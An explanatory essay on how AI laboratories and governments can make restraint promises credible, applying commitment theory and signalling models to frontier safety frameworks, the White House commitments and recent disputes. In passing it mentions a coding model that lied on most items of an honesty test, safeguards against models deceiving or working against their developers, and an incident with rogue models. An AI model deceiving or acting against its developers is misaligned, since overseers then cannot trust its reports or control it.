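# How AI developers and governments can make their promises believable

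## Why promises about AI development are hard to believe

A credible commitment is a promise that others expect the promiser to keep because, when the time comes, the promiser will either have an interest in keeping it or be unable to break it. Economists and scholars of international relations have studied such promises since the 1950s, in areas such as wage bargaining, monetary policy and arms control. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the governments of the countries where they work, may want to promise restraint. A company might promise not to train a stronger model until it has made its last one safe. A government might promise never to use a lead in AI to crush its rivals. These promises work by changing what others expect, so rivals who expect a breach will keep racing as if no promise had been made.

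*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries about AI, explains that game theorists call a commitment credible if others believe it because keeping it will be rational when the time comes. The paper acknowledges that people sometimes believe promises that don't meet this condition. It is still the safer standard, because people will believe a promise that fails it only if they already trust the promiser.

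A hypothetical AI laboratory announces that it will not start its next training run (the long computation, on thousands of chips, that produces a new model) until it has met a list of safety conditions. When the time comes to keep this promise, breaking it would earn the laboratory an illustrative 2 billion dollars, for example by letting it reach customers before its competitors. This sum is G, the gain from breaking the promise.

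Even if the managers are sincere when they make the promise, they will have a reason to break it later. On the day of the announcement they want rivals to slow down, and the promise is a good way to get that. A year later the conditions are still unmet, the chips are ready, and the rivals have already slowed down. Nothing the laboratory does now can change what the rivals did last year, so keeping the promise would only cost it 2 billion dollars. The rivals can work this out on the day of the announcement without thinking the managers are liars, because they can expect the managers to look at the accounts in a year's time. The announcement is also cheap talk, meaning a statement that is as easy to make insincerely as sincerely, so a laboratory with no intention of waiting could issue the same one.

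### Time inconsistency and the power to bind oneself

Economists call the laboratory's plan time-inconsistent because it is the best plan to announce today but will no longer be the best to carry out tomorrow. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the idea its standard form, using houses on a flood plain as one example. A government that wants nobody to build there could announce that it will never pay for dams. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere and the government would save the money. But people know that once the houses stand, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build there and the government pays for the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Once an inventor has done the work, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy the result, and an inventor who foresees this has little reason to start.

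In neither case does the government lie or change its mind. Kydland and Prescott assumed a policymaker with fixed aims that everyone shares, who takes the whole future into account, and the problem arose all the same. Their two-period case shows where. Let S measure how well things turn out, let π₁ and π₂ be the policies in the two periods, and let x₁ and x₂ be what everyone else does. What others do in the first period, X₁, depends partly on the π₂ they expect. A planner who could fix π₂ in advance would set it so that

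∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂ × ∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂X₁/∂π₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂X₂/∂x₁) = 0,

where ∂S/∂π₂ stands for how much S changes when π₂ changes slightly, and so on for the others. A planner who waits until the second period and then does what is best drops the last term, because by then x₁ is history. The two planners agree only if that term is zero, which means that others took no account of the later policy or that their response made no difference. For the laboratory, the last term is the rivals' slowing down. It was the whole point of the promise, and it has vanished from the calculation by the time the managers must decide. The committee that awarded the two economists the Nobel Prize (2004) counted as their key insight that many policy decisions have this defect, with tax rates and monetary policy as its examples.

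Schelling, another economist, had described a remedy two decades before. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Having less freedom can help a negotiator, because one who is known to be free to give way will face pressure to do so. Schelling's example is a buyer who values a house at 20,000 dollars and would like to pay 16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer and can hold out for more. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than 16,000, and will forfeit 5,000 if he does. At any price between 16,000 and 20,000, he would gain less than 4,000 from the house and lose 5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. The seller can see this and settles for 16,000.

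Schelling's 1993 memoir, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, traces the idea of binding oneself to his time in graduate school and recalls that he then saw it at work in years of negotiations over foreign aid. The buyer's bet is meant to extract something from the other side, but the same device can reassure. Schelling noted in 1956 that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. A firm that nobody can sue will find it hard to borrow or sign contracts, because its partners have no way to enforce its promises. He also described a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. Both would be better off if the prisoner could bind himself to silence, but they may find no way to do it. Even if the kidnapper believes the prisoner is sincere, the prisoner will have an incentive to talk once he is free.

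The bet may not bind the buyer, because the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from it. An AI laboratory that pledged money to a friendly foundation would have the same problem if the foundation could quietly cancel the pledge.

### How large the loss must be

A commitment can work with a limited penalty for breaking it, as long as the penalty is large enough. In one two-player game in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), the penalty must be greater than 2 units. If it is smaller, the other player knows that the commitment will be broken anyway, and the player who made it has only imposed a loss on himself. Schelling added that enforcing a promise requires at least someone able to punish and some way to tell whether punishment is due.

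Those two requirements give the basic test. Write p for the chance that someone detects a breach and L for the loss that then follows. If the laboratory keeps its promise, it neither gains nor loses. If it breaks the promise, it gains G for certain and loses L with probability p, which on average leaves it with G − p × L. Keeping the promise is therefore the better choice when

p × L > G.

If a laboratory would gain 2 billion dollars by breaking a promise and has a 25% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed 8 billion dollars to make breaking it unprofitable on average. If the chance of detection rises to 50%, the penalty need only exceed 4 billion, but if it falls to 5%, the penalty must exceed 40 billion. A laboratory that cannot raise the penalty can therefore often make its promise just as believable by making itself easier to monitor.

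The arithmetic assumes that managers are indifferent between a guaranteed sum and a gamble with the same average payoff. A smaller loss would deter a cautious board, and a firm close to bankruptcy might not be deterred by any loss. Somebody must also be able to inflict the loss. Schelling mentioned in 1956 that nobody can strike the usual bargain with a contractor who has no assets to pay damages. A laboratory worth 5 billion dollars is in the same position if the loss needed to pass the test is 8 billion.

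The harder problem is that the audience must judge the promise using its own estimates. Suppose a laboratory would gain 2 billion dollars by breaking its promise, but its rivals put this gain, G, at 5 billion. If the chance of detection is 25%, a loss of 9 billion would be enough to make the laboratory keep its word. The rivals would think it took more than 20 billion, so they would go on racing against a competitor that was in fact going to wait. Managers with a strong conscience would value the 2 billion less and might keep the promise with no penalty at all, but outsiders cannot see their conscience. An honest laboratory may therefore still want to expose itself to a large loss, which its rivals can count and which costs it nothing unless it is falsely accused.

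### Four kinds of cost

The loss L can come from many sources, but some costs that seem to belong in it do not. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classifies the costs that can back up a threat or a promise by when the promiser incurs them and whether they depend on what the promiser does later. Earlier work in international relations had recognised two of the four resulting types, sunk costs and tying hands. Quek named the other two installment costs and reducible costs.

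| Kind of cost | When the promiser pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | The laboratory's version | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Spends 300 million dollars on a testing centre that it cannot resell | None |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Signs a contract, with no way out, to fund safety research for ten years | None |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only after a breach | Promises so publicly that a breach would drive customers away | Adds to L |
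| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, recovered if the promise holds | Deposits 1 billion dollars with a trustee, who returns it if the laboratory waits | Adds to L |

The last column comes from subtracting the payoff of one choice from the payoff of the other. A laboratory that has spent 300 million dollars on a testing centre has lost that money whether or not it waits, so the spending does not change the difference between the two choices. A sunk cost can still show others that a laboratory is sincere, but only if an insincere laboratory would have found it too expensive. Installment costs work the same way if the promiser cannot escape the later payments. If it can, Quek points out, the pledge to make them is itself a promise that somebody may break, and it needs support from a tied hand. In his example, a state that builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally has sunk the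 cost of construction and faces the upkeep in installments.

Quek developed the idea of reducible costs mainly for threats. A government that builds bomb shelters pays for them now and recovers part of the expense through lighter losses if it goes to war, which makes its threat to fight more believable. Patell and Guest adapted the idea to promises of restraint, so that the state recovers its deposit by holding back. The laboratory's 1 billion dollars with the trustee supplies part of the 8 billion that the test requires, and the rest must come from elsewhere.

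CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied the same four kinds of costly signal to AI. Its examples include public pledges to test models (tying hands), investment in testing facilities (sunk), continuing verification and accounting for the use of chips (installment), and investment in models whose workings people can interpret (reducible). The last example shows how easy it is to misapply the categories. An interpretable model may well repay its cost, but if it does so whether or not the laboratory starts its training run early, the repayment doesn't make a promise about training runs more believable. CSET's opening definition, that a costly signal is one whose sender loses something by backing down, also fits tying hands much better than sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it backs down. Judging any proposed cost therefore requires identifying exactly which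 act triggers or refunds it.

### Rivals and the public

Both p and L depend on the audience. A laboratory's promise has two main audiences, its rivals and the public, which differ in what they can find out and what they can do about it.

Rivals care about relative position, so if the laboratory starts early and pulls ahead, they have already been harmed, and a fine paid to somebody else does little for them. They may be able to detect a breach, especially if they are states with intelligence services, but confirming that the promise has been kept is hard. Patell and Guest, writing about promises between states, explain that an adversary would need to verify both that the AI systems it knows about lack the dangerous feature and that there are no other powerful systems it doesn't know about. Checking the second claim might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a country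 to rule out secret data centres. Similarly, a rival of the laboratory would want evidence that the announced run has not begun and that no hidden run is under way. If it did find a breach, it could punish the laboratory mainly by resuming the race.

The public has stronger sanctions, since voters can press for harsh laws, customers can leave, and people who suffer harm can sue. But outsiders see very little of what happens inside a laboratory. Schelling observed in 1956 that pledging one's reputation works only if others know both the original offer and the final outcome. So the public would need a promise in plain terms and a report from someone it trusts on whether the laboratory kept it, but it would not need to inspect the model itself.

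A made-up example shows the effect of this division. Suppose rivals would detect a breach with 50% probability and could inflict a loss of 2 billion dollars, an expected loss of 1 billion. Suppose the public would learn of it with 5% probability and could inflict a loss of 10 billion, an expected loss of half a billion. The total expected loss is 1.5 billion, less than the 2 billion the laboratory would gain by breaking its promise, so the promise fails. If the public learned everything that the rivals learn, the expected loss would be 50% of 12 billion, or 6 billion, and the promise would hold. Rivals cannot solve the problem by announcing what they know, because they profit from accusing a competitor and the public has reason to discount what they say. The laboratory could be more open, but CSET warns that transparency is in tension with privacy and security, and a laboratory that let competitors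 see enough to be certain it was keeping its promise might also show them how to build the model.

The public might also not punish a broken promise at all. Patell and Guest question whether American voters would turn on a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the breach seemed to benefit the United States. But they also cite a survey experiment that found that fear of public disapproval can make assurances credible. Customers might be no stricter with a company that gave them a better product by breaking its word. The public's L is perhaps largest when a breach has visibly hurt someone, and by then the promise has failed its purpose.

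### Power shift and type shift

So far, G, p and L have been treated as constant between the promise and the test. Patell and Guest give two reasons why they may change, and both weaken every device that relies on a future loss.

A power shift is a change in the balance of strength that makes breaking a promise far more rewarding, or punishment far weaker, than when the promise was made. Suppose that our laboratory's current model learns to do much of the work of AI research, so that starting the next run early is now worth 20 billion dollars instead of 2 billion. With a 25% chance of detection, the loss from being caught must now exceed 80 billion dollars to deter the laboratory, and the 8 billion that seemed ample at the start is far too small. The same loss may also deter less over time. Patell and Guest note that if AI brings massive economic growth, sums that are very large by today's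 standards may come to seem trivial. In 1960, Schelling described the predicament among states. A nation known to be close to a decisive surprise weapon may have good reason to renounce it, "if there is any possible way to do so", before a frightened enemy strikes first.

A type shift is a change in who decides, or in what they want. For example, the laboratory's chief executive makes the promise in good faith, but investors then replace her with someone who thinks the safety conditions excessive. This differs from time inconsistency, which arises even when the same people keep the same aims. Even strong evidence about the present managers cannot rule out a type shift. If rivals put the chance of such a replacement before the test at 30%, and expect the successor to break the promise, they cannot be more than 70% sure that it will hold, even if they trust the current chief executive completely.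 Kydland and Prescott noted that a change of administration immediately changes what people expect of policy, before the new government has acted. Similarly, a laboratory can lose credibility when its board quarrels openly, even before anyone is dismissed.

The two shifts can reinforce each other, since an actor that becomes dominant may develop wants it did not have before, and Patell and Guest think adversaries are likely to assume this. The problem is somewhat smaller because, on their account, an adversary may need to trust a promise only until the balance between the two sides changes again. If hostile managers have a 20% chance of taking over the laboratory in any one year, the chance of a takeover is 20% during a one-year promise and about 67% during a five-year promise.

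## Writing a promise whose breach can be seen

The chance of detection, p, combines two separate chances: that outsiders find out what the laboratory did, and that they then agree it broke its promise. Better monitoring raises one of them and better wording raises the other. Suppose outsiders would notice an early start half of the time, but the promise is so loose that they would agree to call it a breach only half of the time. Then p is 25%, which, as before, calls for a loss of more than 8 billion dollars. If clearer wording raised the chance of agreement to 90%, p would rise to 45%, and a loss of about 4.5 billion would be enough. (These figures are as illustrative as the laboratory itself.)

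### The parts of a checkable promise

A checkable promise specifies who is bound, what they must or must not do, what triggers the obligation, what evidence shows compliance, who receives that evidence and by when, and how the text may change. The laboratory has specified almost none of this. It has announced only that it will not start its next training run until it has met its safety conditions.

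The promise should make clear whom it binds, so that outsiders can tell whether the laboratory has started early if it hands the run to a subsidiary or to a partner with its own chips. They also need to know which document counts, because a developer may have several. OpenAI (2026) has published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, alongside its voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns on these issues, describes a similar pair at Anthropic. The promises in its voluntary text are detailed, and those in the text written for the law are much less so.

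A promise needs an exact verb. Amazon has promised not to deploy a model that crosses its danger thresholds until it has suitable safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Amazon only 25% for its policy on halting development, because it had not promised to stop developing such a model. The paper also found it unclear whether "deployment" included use inside the company. "Training" is also ambiguous. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a slowdown that August. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models meant for release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while smaller ones continued. OpenAI disclosed all this, but a laboratory that had promised only to "pause training" could have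 done either of these things and claimed to have kept its word.

The trigger is the event that switches the duty on or off. For the invented laboratory, that event is meeting its safety conditions. The list of conditions needs to be fixed on the day of the promise, and each condition needs a test with a pass mark. Anthropic set itself a goal of roughly this form in February 2026. The goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027, named a report comparing the two sets of findings as the test, and rated its own confidence as moderate. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal as completed on 6 October. The weakness is that Anthropic designed the test, ran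 it and judged the result.

Evidence must also reach someone who can act on it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, borrows an account of accountability with three conditions: others can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification for it, and that body can impose consequences. A report on a company's own website meets only the first condition. Rost rated the laboratories' voluntary commitments the weakest in design of six arrangements for governing AI, though the ratings are one analyst's judgement.

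A promise to do something can't be broken if it has no deadline. According to Gallagher, the AI company xAI missed its own deadline for publishing a safety framework by six months, and outsiders could call it late only because it had set a date. For a promise *not* to do something, the evidence must arrive before the act becomes possible. If a laboratory promises not to start a training run until certain conditions are met, but reports on those conditions after the run has begun, its rivals have already lost ground.

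### How companies kept their promises to the White House

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven AI companies. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find dangers (red-teaming), to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and to report publicly on what their models can do.

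In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 companies. They found no criteria in the text for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt. They then searched only for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. The team attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording.

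The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. None satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

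Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% in Wang and colleagues' summary and 22.9% in their detailed results. The averages differ because Wang and colleagues list Palantir among the 11 companies that scored zero but give it full marks in their tables. Either way, most of the signatories had published nothing to show that they protected their weights.

But a low score does not prove that a company broke its word. Wang and colleagues counted missing disclosure as failure, although the companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments. A company may guard its weights well and keep quiet about how, to avoid helping thieves. Other scores are probably too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking (marking content as AI-made), many of them only because they made no audio or image models. Meta earned the point for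 protecting children through partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also don't show whether a company did anything that it would not have done without signing. So the 53% measures how much the companies can be seen to have done and should not be read as the share of promises they kept.

The most useful finding for someone drafting a promise is that eighteen months after the first signatures, Wang and colleagues, despite careful study, could not tell whether companies that disclosed nothing had kept their commitments. They recommend that each commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show completion. They also want commitments fitted to each company or its place in the supply chain, since it made little sense to ask for stronger protection of model weights from firms that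 mostly do not build models. Finally, they recommend public verification, for example through a report six months after signing that lists what each company did under each commitment.

### Promises triggered by a capability

Most leading developers now make promises through a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. These frameworks are built around if-then commitments. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer will add stronger security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on what should happen when it does, and the promise requires little of the developer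 until then.

The weakness of these threshold promises is that the developer sets the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared companies' thresholds for cyberattacks. A model reaches Google DeepMind's if it adds expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's "High" level depends on what the model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The same model could therefore trigger duties at OpenAI and none at Google DeepMind. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026. Companies often use their own private tests, so outsiders have trouble checking whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds and a shared way of measuring them, but they could not defend a number for biological risk because the evidence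 was too thin. Some promises may have to stay vague for now because nobody knows how to measure the danger.

OpenAI's framework leaves the company a lot of discretion. Test scores inform its decisions, but OpenAI also relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, makes a recommendation, which management can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the process.

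A numerical limit makes a breach easier to see, but a developer can still dispute the breach if the promise doesn't specify which models it covers. In August 2025, Gallagher reports, xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

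The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was about how to interpret the wording of OpenAI's safety framework. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. When OpenAI uses a model at that level internally on a large scale, the framework's list of required safeguards includes protection against misalignment, in which the model might deceive its developers or work against them. OpenAI released the model without all the listed safeguards. In the accompanying safety report, it wrote that it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when high cyber capability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI saw no evidence that the model had this ability, but admitted that it had no robust test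 for it and had relied on substitutes.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules and therefore a California law that requires developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The framework's text mostly supports the critics. The phrase "in conjunction with" was already in its description of the *risk* from such models, so OpenAI did not invent it afterwards. But the list of safeguards beside that description has no such condition. An outside expert reading the list would have expected the safeguards, and OpenAI announced its narrower reading on the day it benefited from that reading. In July 2026, experts again questioned whether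 OpenAI had these safeguards in place, this time after an incident with rogue models, according to Fortune (2026).

A drafter can guard against this by deciding in advance whether the duty applies when a test is too poor to settle the question. Several developers announced in 2025 that they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold. If the duty applies unless the developer can rule out the danger, it still applies when a test is missing. OpenAI read its duty as applying only if the danger was shown, so the lack of a robust test for autonomy helped to excuse the company.

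The most drastic promise in OpenAI's framework has a similar gap. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. By 18 August it had paused many Astra workloads, but some training continued under tighter controls, and it planned to revise the framework. It formally placed the model at Critical only on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. Whether OpenAI owed a complete halt in August depends on whether "might have" counts as reaching the level and whether its new controls counted as the safeguards it had to specify, and OpenAI judged both questions itself.

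Judgement calls can also go the cautious way. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI improves. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explained that Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress. A trigger should therefore state which of the two it refers to, so that a less scrupulous developer can't pick whichever is convenient.

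### How the text may change

An exit clause is a term that lets the promiser revise or leave the promise under stated conditions. Promises without one change anyway. The worst way to change a promise is a silent edit, in which the laboratory replaces the page and leaves the public to compare its conduct with the new wording. Archives can expose silent edits. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that saves successive versions of companies' policies, logged a reorganisation of OpenAI's safety page on 19 August 2026 that replaced a featured link to the 2025 framework with newer material. The log records no weakened promise, but comparing saved versions in the same way would reveal one.

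Announcing a revision at least lets people know that the promise has changed. In April 2025 OpenAI published a new version of its framework with a list of changes. Under the old rules, Fortune (2025) reported, the company would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Now it would consider releasing a "high risk" one after taking steps to reduce the danger. OpenAI said it had removed the "medium" label because that level had played no part in its operations. Readers could compare the two versions. Anthropic goes further with its safety goals, keeping the old wording of each one in a dated archive after completing or substantially changing it. But if a revision takes effect on the day it is announced, a laboratory can revise its promise and start a training run under the new terms the same day.

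A notice period closes that gap. Companies already give one when they change the rules for their customers. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a revised usage policy that would apply from 12 November (Hindustan Times, *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*, 2026). For a promise of restraint, the period should be long enough for rivals to respond. Two weeks' notice would do little for rivals that need three months to restart their own work.

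The strictest arrangement is to require an outsider's consent before a laboratory can change its promise. This protects rivals best, but the outsider might also block a sensible change, for instance when a test has become too easy to mean anything. One solution is to let the laboratory tighten its promise freely and require consent only for loosening it. The choice of outsider matters as much as the clause. Schelling's house buyer, for example, could not rely on a bet with a third party whom the seller might pay to cancel it. OpenAI intends to involve external organisations as it revises its framework, but has not offered them a veto.

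An exit clause can make a promise easier to believe when nothing forces the laboratory to keep it, though an absolute promise would be worth more if something did. Suppose the laboratory's 2 billion dollars comes from a four-month head start worth half a billion a month, and that three months' notice lets its rivals recover three of the four months. Leaving with notice is then worth half a billion, so starting in secret gains only 1.5 billion more. With a 25% chance of detection, a loss of more than 6 billion if caught is enough to prevent a secret start, compared with 8 billion for the absolute promise. The rivals also need to trust only that the laboratory will warn them three months before it stops waiting, not that it will wait whatever happens. New managers who dislike the promise can withdraw without breaking it.

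An absolute promise can also bias the evidence about whether its trigger has occurred. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original safety policy, gave this as a reason the company had withdrawn its pledge to pause. Gallagher reports that he described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since admitting to them could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors carried on. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. Still, if a laboratory can get out of a promise only by denying that the trigger has occurred, outsiders have reason to doubt every denial. A promise that includes an honest way out lets the laboratory admit that the trigger has occurred.

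The conditions for withdrawing from a promise need to be as precise as the promise itself. A laboratory that may withdraw "if circumstances change" can do so at any time, however precise the rest of its promise is, because circumstances always change.

### A real pledge, rewritten

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its next generation of models by at least six weeks, HuffPost Greece reported in *Anthropic* (2026). Pre-training, usually the first stage of building a model, would start in January 2027 instead of November. During the delay, Anthropic would improve the protection of its model weights and raise its standards of alignment, meaning how reliably its models behave as intended. It might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

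As reported, the pledge names the company, the act and the month. It leaves open what progress would satisfy Anthropic, who else would see the evidence, and whether Anthropic would have to wait if it were dissatisfied or could choose not to. A checkable version might read as follows. Its conditions, dates and quantities are invented, and Anthropic has not agreed to any of them.

> The company will not begin pre-training its next generation of models until 15 January 2027 or until it has met two conditions, whichever is later. This also binds its subsidiaries and any partner that trains a model for it. Pre-training means any run that uses more computing power than the company's largest run to date, or that the company intends to grow beyond that size. The first condition is that a named outside security firm has spent 30 days trying to copy the weights of the company's strongest model and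 has failed. The second is that the same model has stayed within the limits on a list of alignment tests, which the company will publish, with the limits, by 15 December 2026. A named outside assessor will receive the full results and, at least 14 days before pre-training begins, will publish a yes or a no for each condition. If the assessor publishes nothing or cannot reach a conclusion, the answer is no. The company may make these terms stricter at any time. It may loosen or abandon them only after 90 days' public notice, with its reasons and the old and new wording side by side, and it will not begin pre-training during those 90 days.

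Under these terms, Anthropic would give up some freedom, mainly to decide in January that it was satisfied. It would not have to publish the security firm's findings, which might help a thief. The public would see only a yes or a no, and would have to trust the assessor about the rest.

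## Showing sincerity by paying a cost in advance

Precise wording helps outsiders recognise a breach, but an insincere laboratory can publish terms as precise as a sincere one's. A laboratory can show that it means what it says by incurring a cost it cannot recover before anyone tests the promise. This sunk cost doesn't affect the later choice of whether to keep the promise, so it is useful only as evidence to others about the laboratory.

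Economists call such a payment a signal. Michael Spence gave the theory its standard form in 1973 with a model of hiring in which employers can see only an applicant's schooling, not their productivity. In his best-known example, one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose schooling reaches a certain threshold and 1 to everyone else. Each unit of schooling costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group one half. Reaching the threshold raises pay by 1, so the less productive group will not study if the threshold is above 1 unit, and the more productive group will study if it is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants correctly, even though schooling in this model does not make them more productive.

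In 1997, James Fearon brought the idea into the study of international relations by distinguishing sinking costs from tying hands, a distinction Quek later extended.

### When a cost separates the sincere from the insincere

Suppose that the invented laboratory could be either sincere or insincere, and its rivals cannot tell which. If they believe its promise and slow down, a sincere laboratory gains something it values at 3 billion dollars, mostly time to make its next model safe. An insincere laboratory gains 2 billion in profit from starting its run early while the others wait. (These figures are illustrative.) The rivals will slow down only if they first see the laboratory spend 2.5 billion on something it cannot resell. A sincere laboratory will spend the money because it still gains half a billion overall, but an insincere one won't because it would lose half a billion. Rivals who see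 the laboratory spend the money can therefore conclude that it is sincere.

Any sum between 2 and 3 billion would have worked. At 1.5 billion both kinds would pay, and at 3.5 billion neither would, so in both cases the rivals would learn nothing. The separating condition is

value of belief to the insincere < cost < value of belief to the sincere.

Now suppose that an early start is worth 5 billion to the insincere laboratory. A cost must exceed 5 billion to deter it, but the sincere laboratory will pay no more than 3 billion, so no cost deters only the insincere one. Both laboratories would pay up to 3 billion. Only the insincere laboratory would pay more than that, up to 5 billion, so rivals who understood the figures would treat a payment of 4 billion as a sign of insincerity.

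The mimicry problem is that insincere actors can copy whatever sincere actors are able to do. It especially affects promises of restraint, because rivals ease off for an insincere laboratory just as they would for a sincere one, and the insincere laboratory can then also gain by breaking its word. A sincere laboratory will be willing to give up more in advance only if it cares about something the insincere one does not, such as whether the next model is safe. A power shift that increases the gain from breaking a promise makes it harder for the sincere laboratory to set itself apart.

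Real signals seldom separate sincere laboratories from insincere ones completely, because nobody knows these values exactly. Suppose a rival initially gives a laboratory a 50% chance of being sincere. If 90% of sincere laboratories would make a certain payment and 30% of insincere ones would, a rival who sees the payment should raise its estimate to 75%. If 90% of insincere laboratories would also make the payment, the estimate should stay at 50%, however large the payment is.

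### A cost that falls more lightly on the sincere

In the hard case, where being believed is worth 3 billion to the sincere laboratory and 5 billion to the insincere one, a cost paid in advance can still distinguish them, but only if it is less than 3 billion for the sincere laboratory and more than 5 billion for the insincere one.

Suppose the laboratory moves half of the staff who build its models to safety research for a year. Product delays cost it 6 billion whether or not it is sincere. A sincere laboratory values the resulting research at 4 billion, so its net cost is 2 billion. Being believed is worth 3 billion to it, so it comes out 1 billion ahead. An insincere laboratory considers the research worthless, so it would end up 1 billion behind, even though being believed is worth 5 billion to it. The move therefore distinguishes sincere laboratories from insincere ones. Schooling works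 the same way in Spence's model, because it costs productive workers half as much as it costs less productive ones.

The example works only if outsiders can tell that the staff are really doing safety research. An insincere laboratory would look for work that it could call safety research but that also made its product better to sell. If it found some, its net cost would fall too, and the gesture would no longer distinguish sincere laboratories from insincere ones.

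In a pure case of tying hands, a promiser suffers only after breaking the promise, so one who keeps it loses nothing. In Fearon's model, leaders therefore do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying their hands carries a greater risk of war.

### Why reassuring a rival is harder than threatening one

Fearon focused mainly on threats. A state that threatens wants its opponent to think it cares a great deal about the dispute, whereas a state that reassures wants the other side to think their aims are compatible. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassurance is systematically harder, partly because honest states have fewer ways to show good intentions without giving up much.

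A government that fully intends to fight loses nothing by saying so in public, because it will never have to endure the embarrassment of backing down. But an honest government that wants to reassure a rival usually has to weaken itself. If it reduces its army, it becomes more vulnerable to third countries as well as to the rival. If it signs an arms agreement, the terms must favour the rival to be persuasive, since a hostile state would willingly sign a balanced agreement. Honest states therefore prefer small gestures, which hostile states can easily copy. Similarly, an AI laboratory that leaves its chips idle to reassure one competitor loses ground to all of them.

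Shifts in power add to the difficulty. A weak state that expects to grow stronger will often cooperate whatever its aims, because early hostility could provoke others into stopping its rise. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, which had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the existing order, but American observers knew that a hostile China would have had good reason to behave the same way. A rising state that stands firm on a threat, however, probably means it, because one that was bluffing would rather back down and wait until it is stronger. Like a weak state's cooperation, restraint by a laboratory that trails its rivals is poor evidence of what it would do with a commanding lead.

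The audience may also misjudge the aim of an act. Yoder points out that a state with hostile aims has a strong incentive to present its cooperative acts as proof of good intentions on the issues its audience cares about most. A laboratory may postpone a release because it is worried about safety or because its model does not work well enough to sell. In either case, it will prefer to cite safety.

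A lack of gestures doesn't prove bad faith either. Yoder notes that even a state that shares its rival's goals may leave the rival to bear the burden of achieving them, as the United States did in the late nineteenth century when it kept its tariffs high while Britain kept world trade open. A laboratory that sincerely wants safer AI might likewise leave expensive safety research to others.

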